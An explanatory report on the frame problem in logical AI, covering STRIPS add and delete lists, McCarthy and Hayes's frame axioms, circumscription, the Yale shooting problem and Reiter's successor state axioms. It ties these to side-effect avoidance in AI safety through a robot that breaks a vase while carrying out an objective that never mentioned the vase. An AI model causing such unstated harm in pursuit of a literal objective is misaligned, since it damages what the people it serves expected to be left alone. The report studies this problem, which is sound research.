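# The frame problem, from logical AI to side-effect avoidance in AI safety

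## How a program represents actions, change and goals

The frame problem is the difficulty of describing change in artificial intelligence (AI). A program that reasons about its actions needs a description of what each action changes and some way to determine the far larger number of things it leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in formal logic, that some course of action would reach its goal. Philosophers later extended the name to the broader puzzle of how any thinker picks out what matters from everything it knows. Since 2016, some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, have compared the frame problem with the worry that an agent might carry out its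 instructions but wreck something nobody thought to mention.

How similar the frame problem is to the problem of avoiding side effects depends on how programs represent the world, as this example shows. A robot stands by the door of a room, next to a box. Its job is to get the box to the window. A vase stands on the floor in the middle of the room. If the robot carries the box straight across, it will knock the vase over. It can avoid the vase by going round by the corner, but that takes longer.

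### States, fluents and actions

A *state* is a description of how things are at one moment. McCarthy and Hayes used the word "situation" for the complete state of the universe at an instant. They acknowledged that nobody could describe a situation completely, so their program would work with individual facts about situations. A *fluent* is a fact of this kind that can change over time, such as whether the vase is intact. In their notation, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, usually true or false.

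Seven fluents are enough to describe the room: `robot-at-door`, `robot-at-corner`, `robot-at-window`, `box-at-door`, `box-at-window`, `holding-box` and `vase-intact`. Planning programs commonly store a state as the set of fluents that are true, and count every other fluent as false. The initial state is therefore {`robot-at-door`, `box-at-door`, `vase-intact`}. This convention is still standard. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) applies it to a robot that has to bring a cake from the backyard into a kitchen with a dog in it.

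Seven true-or-false fluents allow 2⁷ = 128 different combinations, many of them absurd, such as the robot being in two places at once. The number doubles with each new fluent, so describing an action state by state soon becomes impractical. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten light bulbs, which have 1,024 possible states between them, even though flipping one switch changes only one bulb. A description that states that one change and leaves the other nine bulbs implicit is much shorter.

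The best-known format for representing actions comes from STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 for a wheeled robot called Shakey. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) lists moving between locations and pushing objects among Shakey's actions. In this format, an *action* has a *precondition*, which is the set of fluents that must be true before the robot can perform it. Its *effects* are an add list of fluents that become true and a delete list of fluents that stop being true.

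| Action | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up | `robot-at-door`, `box-at-door` | `holding-box` | `box-at-door` |
| cross the middle | `robot-at-door`, `holding-box` | `robot-at-window` | `robot-at-door`, `vase-intact` |
| go to the corner | `robot-at-door`, `holding-box` | `robot-at-corner` | `robot-at-door` |
| go on to the window | `robot-at-corner`, `holding-box` | `robot-at-window` | `robot-at-corner` |
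| put down | `robot-at-window`, `holding-box` | `box-at-window` | `holding-box` |

To compute the state after an action, the planner checks the precondition, takes away the delete list and puts in the add list:

new state = (old state \ delete list) ∪ add list

Anything on neither list keeps its old value. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) calls this the frame assumption. The entry for picking up the box doesn't mention the vase, so a vase that was intact before is still intact afterwards.

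The table names particular places to keep it short. Real planning domains use general descriptions with blanks for the objects, and each description can stand for a very large number of specific actions. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that a single "load" action, with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations to fill the blanks, stands for 45 million possible actions.

McCarthy and Hayes had written actions as sentences of logic, in the *situation calculus*. The expression *result(p, σ, s)* stands for the situation that results when person *p* carries out action *σ* in situation *s*. One of their laws is roughly that if *p* is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when *p* opens it with that key. The STRIPS formula copies every unlisted fluent forward automatically, but a set of logical sentences yields only what those sentences entail,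 and a sentence about picking up a box entails nothing about a vase.

### Goals and plans

A *goal*, in this style of planning, is a set of fluents that must be true at the end. For the robot it is {`box-at-window`}. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action's precondition holds when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. Here is the short one, worked through:

- start: {`robot-at-door`, `box-at-door`, `vase-intact`}
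- after picking up: {`robot-at-door`, `holding-box`, `vase-intact`}
- after crossing the middle: {`robot-at-window`, `holding-box`}
- after putting down: {`robot-at-window`, `box-at-window`}

The last state contains `box-at-window`, so this is a plan. The route by the corner is also a plan. It takes four actions and ends in the same state, except that `vase-intact` is still in it. The definition does not rank the two plans. A planner that looks for the fewest actions will return the one that breaks the vase.

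Of the 128 possible sets, 64 contain `box-at-window` and satisfy the goal equally well, though half of them lack `vase-intact`. Likewise, in the kitchen example, the dog's location is part of the state, but the goal is only that the cake be in the kitchen.

A *planning agent* chooses actions by predicting their results in a model and comparing those results with a goal. Aiello and Georgievski list the strong assumptions behind the simplest version, classical planning. The agent knows the whole initial state, each action has exactly one outcome, and nothing in the world changes except through the actions in the model. For example, no cat walks through the room and nobody comes in to move the vase. Many later planners relax one or more of these assumptions.

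### Reward functions

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, has a different way of stating what the agent is for. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and a number comes back, the reward. The *reward function* is the rule that fixes this number. The agent's task is to make the total as large as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

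total = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when it puts the box down by the window and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.9. On the straight route it gets the reward on the third action, where it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. On the corner route it gets the reward on the fourth, where it is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The robot therefore does better on the straight route, which goes through the vase.

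If breaking the vase loses *c* points, the straight route is worth 0.81 − 0.9*c*, because the vase breaks on the second action. The corner route is then better whenever *c* is more than 0.09. A very small penalty is enough in this room, but somebody has to think of the vase and add the penalty. With a longer detour or a bigger reward for speed, 0.09 would be too little, so whoever writes the penalty also has to get its size roughly right. A goal condition has no sizes to set, since `vase-intact` is either in the goal or not.

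Much of reinforcement learning assumes that reward can express any goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this "reward hypothesis" among three implicit assumptions that the field should relax. The dispute seems to matter little in the vase example, because a reward function can express "deliver the box and spare the vase", and the problem is that nobody included the second part.

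In this report, *objective* means any specification of what an agent should achieve, whether a goal condition, a reward function or, with newer systems, an instruction in ordinary language.

### Prediction and permission

Two quite different faults can end with a broken vase.

In the first case, `vase-intact` is missing from the delete list for crossing the middle, perhaps because whoever wrote the model did not realise how far the box sticks out. The planner computes that the straight route ends with the box at the window and the vase standing, but when the robot takes that route, the vase falls. Because unlisted fluents carry over, the model made a definite, false prediction that the vase would survive.

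The second fault can occur even when the entry is restored and the model is accurate. The planner computes that crossing the middle will break the vase, checks the resulting state against the goal, finds `box-at-window` there and returns the plan. Every part of the program has worked as designed, but the objective includes no penalty for breaking the vase.

The first fault concerns predicting what an action will change, and the second, specifying what the agent may change. An accurate model settles only the first, even if it covers people as well as furniture. If the model included a fluent for the owner's annoyance, the planner would correctly predict that crossing the middle will annoy the owner, but it would still cross.

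The two faults also need separate repairs, because the vase is safe only when the model includes the breakage and the goal rules it out. Suppose the designer adds `vase-intact` to the goal. With the accurate model, the straight route no longer counts as a plan, and the robot goes round by the corner. With the faulty model, the straight route still appears to satisfy both conditions, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, points out that ruling out an effect in the goal may not prevent it if the model shows the effect as impossible. The paper takes its robot and vase from a 2016 paper on AI safety.

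The same distinction matters in defining a *side effect*. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* informally defines it as any change to the state that results from a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The paper on learned models replaces "the state" with "the real world", because an inaccurate model can fail to predict a side effect. If the first definition were applied inside the faulty model, the broken vase would not count. Both definitions are very broad. They include even the robot's own move to the window, which nobody minds, because the goal was only about the box. A side effect that people do mind is called *negative*. "Don't break the vase" is an *unstated constraint*, a limit that people expected the robot to respect but left out of the objective.

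People can leave such a thing out of a goal for many reasons. Klassen and colleagues describe a designer who never thinks of the vase, a designer who doesn't know that the model has a fluent for it, and an untrained user who assumes the machine will fill in the obvious, as a person would. The model and the goal usually matched when one expert wrote both by hand. Klassen and colleagues expect them to match less well when the model is learned from data, because the person who states the goal may know little about what the model contains.

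The problems of prediction and permission coincide when the model has no fluent for the vase. The planner cannot predict that the vase will break, and the designer cannot directly forbid breaking it, because the model has no term for the vase's condition. Such gaps are not unusual. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complex real setting is bound to be incomplete, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it.

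Reinforcement learning blurs the line in another way. A learning agent can estimate from experience how much reward tends to follow each action, and act on those estimates without predicting what the room will look like afterwards. Such a robot might break a hundred vases in training and never learn to avoid them, because the reward was the same each time. It would be a stretch to say that it foresaw breaking the next one. Yet the fix is on the permission side. If the training environment deducts reward whenever a vase breaks, the robot's estimates will shift towards the corner route, even without a model of vases.

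### Two senses of "frame problem"

The frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes meant it is one part of the problem of prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes it as the problem of writing logical formulas for what actions do without also writing a great many formulas (frame axioms) for what they obviously don't do. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett knowingly used the term for a larger problem, which he called "the whole pudding", a phrase he borrowed from Hayes. This larger problem is how a robot that knows a million things comes to think of the vase, and to ignore the date and the price of the box, without checking each item first. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, reports that AI researchers, including Hayes, protested that the philosophers' issues had no connection with the original problem. From here on, "frame problem" by itself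 means the 1969 problem of representing what actions leave unchanged, and "relevance problem" means the philosophers' larger problem.

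## The telephone example of 1969: listing what does not change

McCarthy and Hayes split the problem of building an intelligent machine into representing the world so that the solutions to the machine's problems follow from the representation, and finding those solutions. Their 1969 paper is only about the representation. To set aside the search for proofs, they imagined a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". A person gives this program a step-by-step proof that a strategy will reach a goal. The program checks each step and, if the proof is valid, carries out the strategy. If nobody can write a proof for an obviously good strategy, the representation must be at fault.

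### The missing step in the proof

One of their test cases is a telephone call. A person *p* wants to talk to *q*, and has a strategy with two steps: look *q* up in the phone book, then dial. Since *p* can only dial the number that *p* believes to be *q*'s, the second step is to dial *p*'s idea of *q*'s number. McCarthy and Hayes began with seven premises, which in ordinary English are roughly these:

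1. At the start, *p* has the phone book.
2. At the start, the phone book lists *q*.
3. If *p* has the phone book and it lists *q*, then after looking *q* up, *p* has the right idea of *q*'s number.
4. If *q* is at home and *p* has a telephone, then *p* is in conversation with *q* after dialling *q*'s number.
5. At the start, *q* is at home.
6. The object named Telephone is a telephone.
7. At the start, *p* has it.

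The conclusion doesn't follow from these seven premises. The first three establish that *p* has the right number in *s₁*, the situation after the look-up. The dialling also happens in *s₁*, so the fourth premise yields a conversation only if *q* is at home and *p* has a telephone in that situation. The fifth and seventh premises establish these facts only for *s₀*, the starting situation. None of the seven premises rules out the telephone vanishing when *p* opens the book.

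McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by rewriting the third premise to add that, after *p* looks up the number, *q* is still where *q* was and *p* still has everything *p* had. The proof now works, but they called the additions "quite ad hoc". The one about *q* is also doubtful as a general law, since *q* could go out while *p* is looking up the number.

In McCarthy and Hayes's notation, *phone-number(q)* does not take a situation as an argument, so *q*'s number is the same in every situation and no axiom is needed to preserve it from one situation to the next. Such axioms are needed only for facts that the notation allows to change.

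### Counting what stays the same

The fourth premise is an *effect axiom*, a statement of what an action changes:

at(q, home(q), s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ telephone(x) → in-conversation(p, q, result(p, dial(phone-number(q)), s))

If *q* is at home in situation *s* and *p* has a telephone *x*, then *p* and *q* are in conversation in the situation that results when *p* dials *q*'s number.

The addition about *p*'s belongings, written out separately, is a *frame axiom*:

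has(p, x, s) → has(p, x, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s))

In words: whatever *p* has in situation *s*, *p* still has after looking up *q* in the phone book.

Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, note that frame axioms don't normally follow from the effect axioms, so somebody has to supply them. Some also need conditions. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, so the frame axiom saying that unbroken objects stay unbroken can cover only objects that weren't dropped or aren't fragile.

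McCarthy and Hayes noted that with *n* actions and *m* fluents, they might have to write *mn* statements that an action does not change a fluent. For example, 10 actions and 50 fluents make 500 pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 20 pairs need an effect axiom and the other 480 need a statement that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. With 100 actions and 500 fluents, still at two changes per action, the number of effects grows tenfold to 200, while the number of non-effects grows more than a hundredfold to 49,800.

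These are counts of *kinds* of action and *kinds* of fact. The *x* in the frame axiom above stands for any object, so one axiom covers the telephone, the phone book and *p*'s umbrella, and adding more objects of the same sort requires no new axioms. The number of axioms grows with the number of kinds, and McCarthy (1987), in a draft called *The Frame Problem Today*, accordingly thought the problem most severe for large databases of general common-sense knowledge.

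A computer can easily store 480 sentences, and a program could generate many of them. The objection to listing them is partly about upkeep. Whoever adds an eleventh action to the example has to consider 50 fluents, 48 of which the action doesn't change, and overlooking one leaves a gap in later proofs. The other part of the objection is that people seem to know what an action changes without listing everything else. Hayes felt that there should be an "economical and principled way of succinctly saying what changes an action makes" that doesn't need such a list either. Schubert (1990) quotes this passage in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*.

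### Writing the axioms and reasoning with them

Even with a complete set of frame axioms, a program has to apply them. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, calls the effort of specifying non-effects the representational frame problem and the effort of computing them the inferential frame problem. In his example, a nephew murders his aunt by pouring poisoned milk into her tea, which she drinks. The axiom for drinking poison applies only to someone who is alive at the time, and the program is given only the fact that the aunt was alive before the milk was poured. It therefore needs a frame axiom stating that people who are alive stay alive when substances are mixed.

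Carrying one fact past one action takes one extra step. If the last action in a 21-action plan depends on five facts from the start, the program has to apply frame axioms 100 times to carry those facts past the first 20 actions. A general-purpose theorem prover also has no reliable way to identify which five facts will matter. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, described an early robot system at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) that had to re-establish all the unchanged and irrelevant properties of the world after every action.

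Writing fewer axioms does not automatically reduce the reasoning a program must do. Raymond Reiter's later solution needs only one axiom for each fluent and no separate frame axioms, but Thielscher points out that a program may still have to carry each fact through every intermediate situation.

McCarthy argued that such proofs need not be long. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had suggested that most of their steps would show that something was still true. In the 1987 draft, McCarthy replied with the example of a robot that has performed 1,000 actions and needs to know whether a block has kept its colour. If all the actions were moves of blocks, and moving blocks changes only where blocks are, one step is enough to prove that the colour is unchanged. However, the program must be able to reason about whole sets of fluents and sequences of actions, and McCarthy conceded that the full machinery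 went beyond any existing system of axioms for AI. If the effects of actions follow no pattern, the program might still have to trace every fluent through every action, and McCarthy observed that a person would be no better off.

### The remedies of 1969

McCarthy and Hayes sketched three ways to avoid the long list. One was to attach a group of fluents to a "frame" and describe each action by naming only the fluents in the group that it changes. They took the idea from programming, where an assignment statement gives one variable a new value and leaves the others alone. Walking from *x* to *y* could then be an assignment to the walker's location:

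location(p) := tryfor(y, x)

Here *tryfor(y, x)* is *y* if *p* can get there and *x* if something blocks the way. Nobody has to add that *p*'s telephone is unaffected. According to McCarthy's notes for *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), the word "frame" meant a frame of reference, like the coordinate systems of physics. A change in one coordinate leaves the others as they were.

Whoever tells the program about a new fluent must also attach it to the right frame, unless some general mechanism does so. By 1987 McCarthy saw this as a drawback, because he had wanted programs to take in facts one at a time, as people can, without the teacher having to know how the program organises them.

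They also suggested an operator called "normally". The program could take the statement that dialling normally leads to a conversation and conclude that dialling will probably lead to one, unless it had information to the contrary, such as a report that the phone system is down. They designed the operator mainly for the qualification problem, which is that no one can list everything that might stop an action from working. For example, someone may have torn out the page, or *q* may have fallen ill. But they thought it might also handle many frame axioms, so that *p* would normally still have the telephone after looking up a number. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

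The last suggestion came from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's work on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. The program assumes that everything true before an action is still true afterwards, adds the action's effects, and then removes whatever it must to restore consistency. Suppose a robot takes a box from the door to the window. The program now places the box at both the door and the window, so it must remove one location. It should remove the old one, but removing the new one would also restore consistency, so the method needs a good rule for choosing. McCarthy and Hayes had not investigated the method in detail.

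All three suggestions replace the list with some form of *persistence default*, the rule that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. Stating that rule in logic proved much harder than it looks. Hayes's survey, *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), described the methods proposed so far in a uniform notation and related the frame problem to the question of how a robot should adjust its beliefs when evidence contradicts them.

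### STRIPS takes actions out of the logic

At SRI, Cordell Green had built a planner that worked entirely by proving theorems. To get a box to a certain place, it searched for a proof that a situation exists in which the box is there. If it found a proof, the proof contained the plan. The planner needed frame axioms such as "an object stays where it is when the robot goes from one place to another". Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in a technical note on *STRIPS*, considered the need for these axioms the more serious of the system's two main drawbacks. The other was that it mixed the search for a plan with the search for proofs about each state.

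Their remedy was to use add and delete lists and carry over every unlisted fact. They gave up on deriving the new state by logic and computed it from the lists with a separate procedure. They used the theorem prover only to answer questions about a single state, such as whether that state satisfies the goal.

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, reported that the program found a plan of four actions for gathering three boxes in one place. Green's system had failed on this problem and solved only a simpler version that needed two actions. But STRIPS also searched differently, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the new treatment of unchanged facts.

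In the example with 10 actions and 50 true-or-false fluents, 20 entries on the lists replace 20 effect axioms and 480 frame axioms. Reasoning also takes less computation, because no proof steps are needed to show that a fact on neither list still holds after an action. Fikes and Nilsson's program stored the initial state once and recorded each later state as two short lists of differences, so it didn't even have to copy the unchanged facts.

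The tradeoff is that mistakes are more dangerous in STRIPS. A theorem-proving planner that lacks a frame axiom it needs can't complete the proof, so it does nothing. If an entry is missing from a delete list, STRIPS may find a plan that depends on a false prediction, and the robot will try to carry it out.

The rule also depends on the classical-planning assumption that only the planned actions change anything, one of the limits that Fikes and Nilsson (1993) acknowledged in *STRIPS, a retrospective*. In the telephone example, *q* would stay at home under the rule, just as *p* would keep the telephone, even though *q*, unlike the telephone, can leave unaided.

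Some facts also change because others do. If one box is next to another, pushing either away makes that false, even though the entry for pushing lists only locations. STRIPS dealt with this by dividing facts into basic ones, such as locations, and derived ones, such as being next to something. The delete lists had to cover only the basic facts, and STRIPS recorded which basic facts each derived fact depended on. In his 1980 notes, McCarthy called the STRIPS rule "rather naive" and questioned whether common-sense knowledge divides so neatly. For example, if Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, Pat's car and clothes may or may not have gone too, depending on whether Pat was moving house or taking a trip.

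Fikes and Nilsson later described their own solution as "vague and flawed". They recalled that there were no formal theories of default reasoning to draw on when they devised it, "and we did not invent them". Even so, most research on automatic planning built on STRIPS for many years.

After Shakey carried out a step, the real room often differed from what the planner had predicted. Fikes and Nilsson therefore added a program that worked backwards from the goal to find which facts had to hold after each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. It checked those facts as Shakey went along and called for a new plan if the existing one could no longer be used. It ignored everything else, since most features of a room don't affect whether a plan will work. If Shakey had knocked over a vase on the way, the check would still have passed unless a later step depended on the vase.

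## The Yale shooting problem: assuming that facts persist

STRIPS carried unlisted facts forward with a procedure outside the logic. The same rule is hard to express inside classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A persistence default requires conclusions that can be withdrawn. If a program knows only that a robot moved a red block, it should conclude that the block is still red. If it then learns that the robot moved the block into a pot of blue paint, it should withdraw that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this kind of exception, and nobody can list all such exceptions beforehand.

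Around 1980 several researchers developed *nonmonotonic* logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) surveyed kinds of default reasoning, including a "frame default" that lets a program conclude that a fact still holds after an action if the fact held before and nothing the program can derive contradicts it. McCarthy developed a different approach, circumscription, which for some years seemed to solve the frame problem.

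### As few abnormalities as possible

People often assume that the things they know to have some property are the only things that have it. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, turned this habit into a formal rule. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, then applied the rule to the property of being abnormal. For actions, the central axiom can take this form:

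holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

If fluent *f* holds in situation *s*, and action *a* is not abnormal with respect to *f* in *s*, then *f* still holds afterwards. This one axiom covers every action and every fluent, but a program can apply it only after establishing which cases are normal. Circumscription adds the assumption that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it.

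In logic, a *model* is a complete way things could be that makes all the axioms true. Each model has a set of abnormalities, which are the triples (*f*, *a*, *s*) for which *ab* is true. A model is *minimal* if no comparable model has a set of abnormalities that is a proper subset of its own. The program may conclude only what is true in every minimal model. *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (Lifschitz, 2015) notes that models are compared by subset, not by number of abnormalities, so a model whose only abnormality is A is not preferred to one whose abnormalities are B and C. Minimising abnormalities limits what a program believes has changed, whereas penalties on change in reinforcement learning limit what an agent does.

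McCarthy tried the method on a world of blocks that a robot could move and paint. His axioms made moving a block abnormal with respect to its location and painting it abnormal with respect to its colour. Everything else was supposed to stay the same by default, without frame axioms. He wrote that the axioms solved the frame problem for this world.

### Fred and the gun

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the method on an even simpler story. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person, whom later versions call Fred. The authors worked at Yale, hence the name "Yale shooting problem". They used four axioms:

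1. Fred is alive in the starting situation, *S₀*.
2. The gun is loaded after someone loads it.
3. If someone shoots when the gun is loaded, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. Facts persist unless something is abnormal, as in the formula above.

None of the axioms mentions waiting, so by default waiting should change nothing. The gun should still be loaded when someone fires it, and Fred should die. This is the intended model. But the axioms also have a minimal model in which the gun unloads itself during the wait:

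| | *S₁*, after loading | *S₂*, after waiting | *S₃*, after shooting | Abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | one: (alive, shoot, *S₂*) |
| Unloading model | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | one: (loaded, wait, *S₁*) |

(The gun is still loaded at the end of the intended model because no axiom makes the shot empty it.)

Every model of the axioms contains at least one of the two abnormalities in the table. The gun is loaded in *S₁*, by the second axiom. If it is still loaded in *S₂*, the third axiom makes the shooting abnormal. If it isn't, the fourth axiom makes the waiting abnormal. Circumscription keeps both models because each has only one abnormality, and neither model's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's. The program can still conclude that Fred is alive after the wait, but it can't conclude whether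 he is alive or dead at the end of the story.

Counting abnormalities instead of comparing sets wouldn't help, since each model has one, and it could make matters worse. Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, used a version in which the shot also empties the gun. The intended model then has two changes when the gun is fired, while the unloading model still has only one, so a program that chose the model with fewer changes would conclude that Fred survives.

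Researchers already knew that defaults can conflict. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not, a program told that Richard Nixon was both should draw no conclusion about his pacifism. That conflict involves two rules, but in the shooting story a single rule, that facts persist, supports two incompatible outcomes. Someone who applies it from the start of the story forwards concludes that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. Someone who works backwards from the end concludes that Fred stays alive, so the gun wasn't loaded when it was fired and must have become unloaded during the wait. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to devise, and concluded that all three logics were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning.

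In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), McCarthy was surprised by such general pessimism "on the small amount of evidence you have", and suggested that different axioms might be enough. He had already encountered a similar problem in his own paper. Given that things normally don't fly, that canaries normally do, and that Tweety is a canary, plain circumscription could not settle whether Tweety flies, because Tweety could be an exception to either default.

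Not everybody agrees that the unloading model is a mistake. In a debate about the example (Shanahan and Hayes 1998), Murray Shanahan, who had just written a book on the frame problem, held that any solution needs to handle it. Hayes replied that it had never been a problem. The axioms contain no information about waiting, so they leave open the possibility that waiting might routinely unload guns. If somebody takes a loaded gun behind a curtain for a while and it then fails to fire, most people would suspect that somebody had unloaded it there. Hayes thought that people are sure about the gun in the story because they know about metal, bullets and solid objects, and that they would be less sure about a paper gun with a bullet made of ice.

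Hayes is right that the four axioms don't rule out such a gun. But the persistence default was meant to let a program draw the ordinary conclusion without being given the physics of guns, and circumscription was supposed to supply that default. If it can't do so for the waiting step, it fails by the standard McCarthy set for it.

### Repairs, and a stolen car

The quickest repair is to prefer models in which changes come as late as possible. This rule selects the intended model, in which nothing abnormal happens until the shot, over the unloading model, in which something abnormal happens during the wait. Yoav Shoham built a logic on this principle, Lifschitz adapted circumscription to express it, and Kautz developed his own version.

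Kautz also described a case that this approach gets wrong. He leaves his car in the car park in the morning and later learns that it is gone. A program that delays every change as long as possible will infer that the car was there until just before he found out, but a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after he parked. Kautz concluded that the approach used the order of events as a substitute for the order of causes, and that a proper treatment would need a richer theory of causation.

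Hanks and McDermott objected more generally to such repairs. Circumscription was attractive because one simple rule, independent of the problem, was supposed to pick out the right conclusions. They argued that if a researcher must first work out which models are right and then write a special axiom to select them, the preference for late changes is the real theory and circumscription adds little.

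Another repair is to minimise causes instead of changes. McCarthy mentioned "reifying causes" in his reply, which means treating them as objects that the axioms can refer to. Suppose the program has a list of causal laws, including one that shooting a loaded gun causes death. This law is on the list whether or not the gun is loaded in a particular story. For the gun to unload itself, the list would need another law, that waiting causes unloading. That would make the list strictly longer, so minimising it rules out the model in which the gun unloads itself.

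Andrew Baker's method (1989) gets a similar result without a separate list of causes. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, explain that McCarthy's version lets the facts in each situation vary during the minimisation, while Baker's varies the *result* function, which determines the situation each action leads to. Baker also adds axioms to guarantee that the necessary situations exist, whether or not the story reaches them. In one of these, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Shooting is abnormal there in every model, so a model can't avoid that abnormality by having the gun become unloaded during the wait. The unloading would only add another abnormality, so the minimisation rules it out. The drawback, according to Vo and Foo, is that the designer has to fit the axioms and the minimisation to each domain.

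### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs no minimising at all. It works in ordinary monotonic logic, and Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, set out the derivation step by step. Applied to Fred, it starts from the effect axioms. Write *do(a, s)* for the situation after action *a*, suppose that the shot empties the gun, and leave out the condition that the action must be possible:

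- a = load → Loaded(do(a, s))
- a = shoot → ¬Loaded(do(a, s))
- a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s) → ¬Alive(do(a, s))

Next comes a *completeness assumption*, that these axioms cover every way in which either fluent can change. If the gun goes from loaded to unloaded, the action must have been a shot:

Loaded(s) ∧ ¬Loaded(do(a, s)) → a = shoot

Similarly, if the gun becomes loaded, someone loaded it. If Fred dies, someone fired the gun while it was loaded, and if he is already dead, he stays dead. Statements that give the possible causes of a change are called explanation closure axioms. Andrew Haas and Schubert had used them before Reiter, who showed how to produce them systematically from the effect axioms.

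The effect axioms and the closure axioms for each fluent then combine into one *successor state axiom*:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)

Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was loaded already and the action was not a shot. Fred is alive afterwards if he was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. The general form, for any fluent *F*, is

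F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

where γ⁺ is the condition under which the action makes *F* true and γ⁻ the condition under which it makes *F* false. The two conditions must never hold together.

The proof that Fred dies is now short. Loading makes Loaded true in *S₁*, and Fred is still alive there because loading is not shooting. Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so both fluents keep their values in *S₂*. The shot then makes Alive false. A gun that unloads itself during the wait would contradict the axiom for Loaded. The proof also needs axioms stating that load, wait and shoot are different actions, because otherwise "wait" might be another name for "shoot".

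The saving comes from the variable *a*, which ranges over all actions. With 10 actions and 50 fluents, 50 successor state axioms replace the *mn* = 500 effect and frame axioms. A full theory also needs a precondition axiom for each action, for a total of 60, plus axioms that state that the actions are distinct. Successor state axioms are longer than frame axioms, but each mentions only the actions that affect its fluent. Adding a whistling action to Fred's story therefore leaves the axioms for Loaded and Alive unchanged.

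Adding an "unload" action is less convenient because the designer has to rewrite the existing axiom for Loaded, which implies that only a shot empties the gun. The completeness assumption also fails if the theory contains general constraints, such as a rule that two blocks can't each be on top of the other, because a constraint can imply effects that no effect axiom lists. Bacchus and colleagues therefore assume that there are no such constraints.

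### In what sense the problem is solved

Shanahan's *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) discusses the Yale shooting problem at length and devotes a chapter to the preference for late changes. His later article for the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", citing the book and Lifschitz's article. He means that several solutions are adequate for logic-based AI research, though a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects.

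A solution to the Yale shooting problem might still fail on another story, so researchers needed a way to judge new logics beyond testing them on examples. *Temporal Action Logics* describes how Erik Sandewall analysed a range of proposals and, for each one, established bounds on the classes of problems for which it gave exactly the intended conclusions.

Lifschitz bases his case on Reiter's older frame default, which he points out Hanks and McDermott never tested. Their default logic version instead used a rule that assumes things are not abnormal, together with McCarthy-style axioms. In 1987 other researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog behave much like Reiter's defaults, and this eventually led to programs called answer set solvers, which can reason with the frame default automatically. In these programs an effect is written as a one-way rule. The solver can derive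 that Fred is dead from "the gun is loaded" and "someone shoots", but it can't use the same rule to infer from Fred being alive that the gun is unloaded, so it never produces the model in which the gun becomes unloaded.

By 2001 engineers had used this method in a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle's crew could still manoeuvre it in space after several parts of its thruster system had failed. One of the program's rules was a frame default for the values on wires. Flipping a switch directly changed only the switch's position, and the program derived the other effects from a description of the system. Lifschitz notes that explanation closure doesn't extend easily to such indirect effects. The shuttle program is stronger evidence for the method than another proof about the Yale shooting problem, because it dealt with a complicated real device, though engineers had described all the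 relevant parts beforehand.

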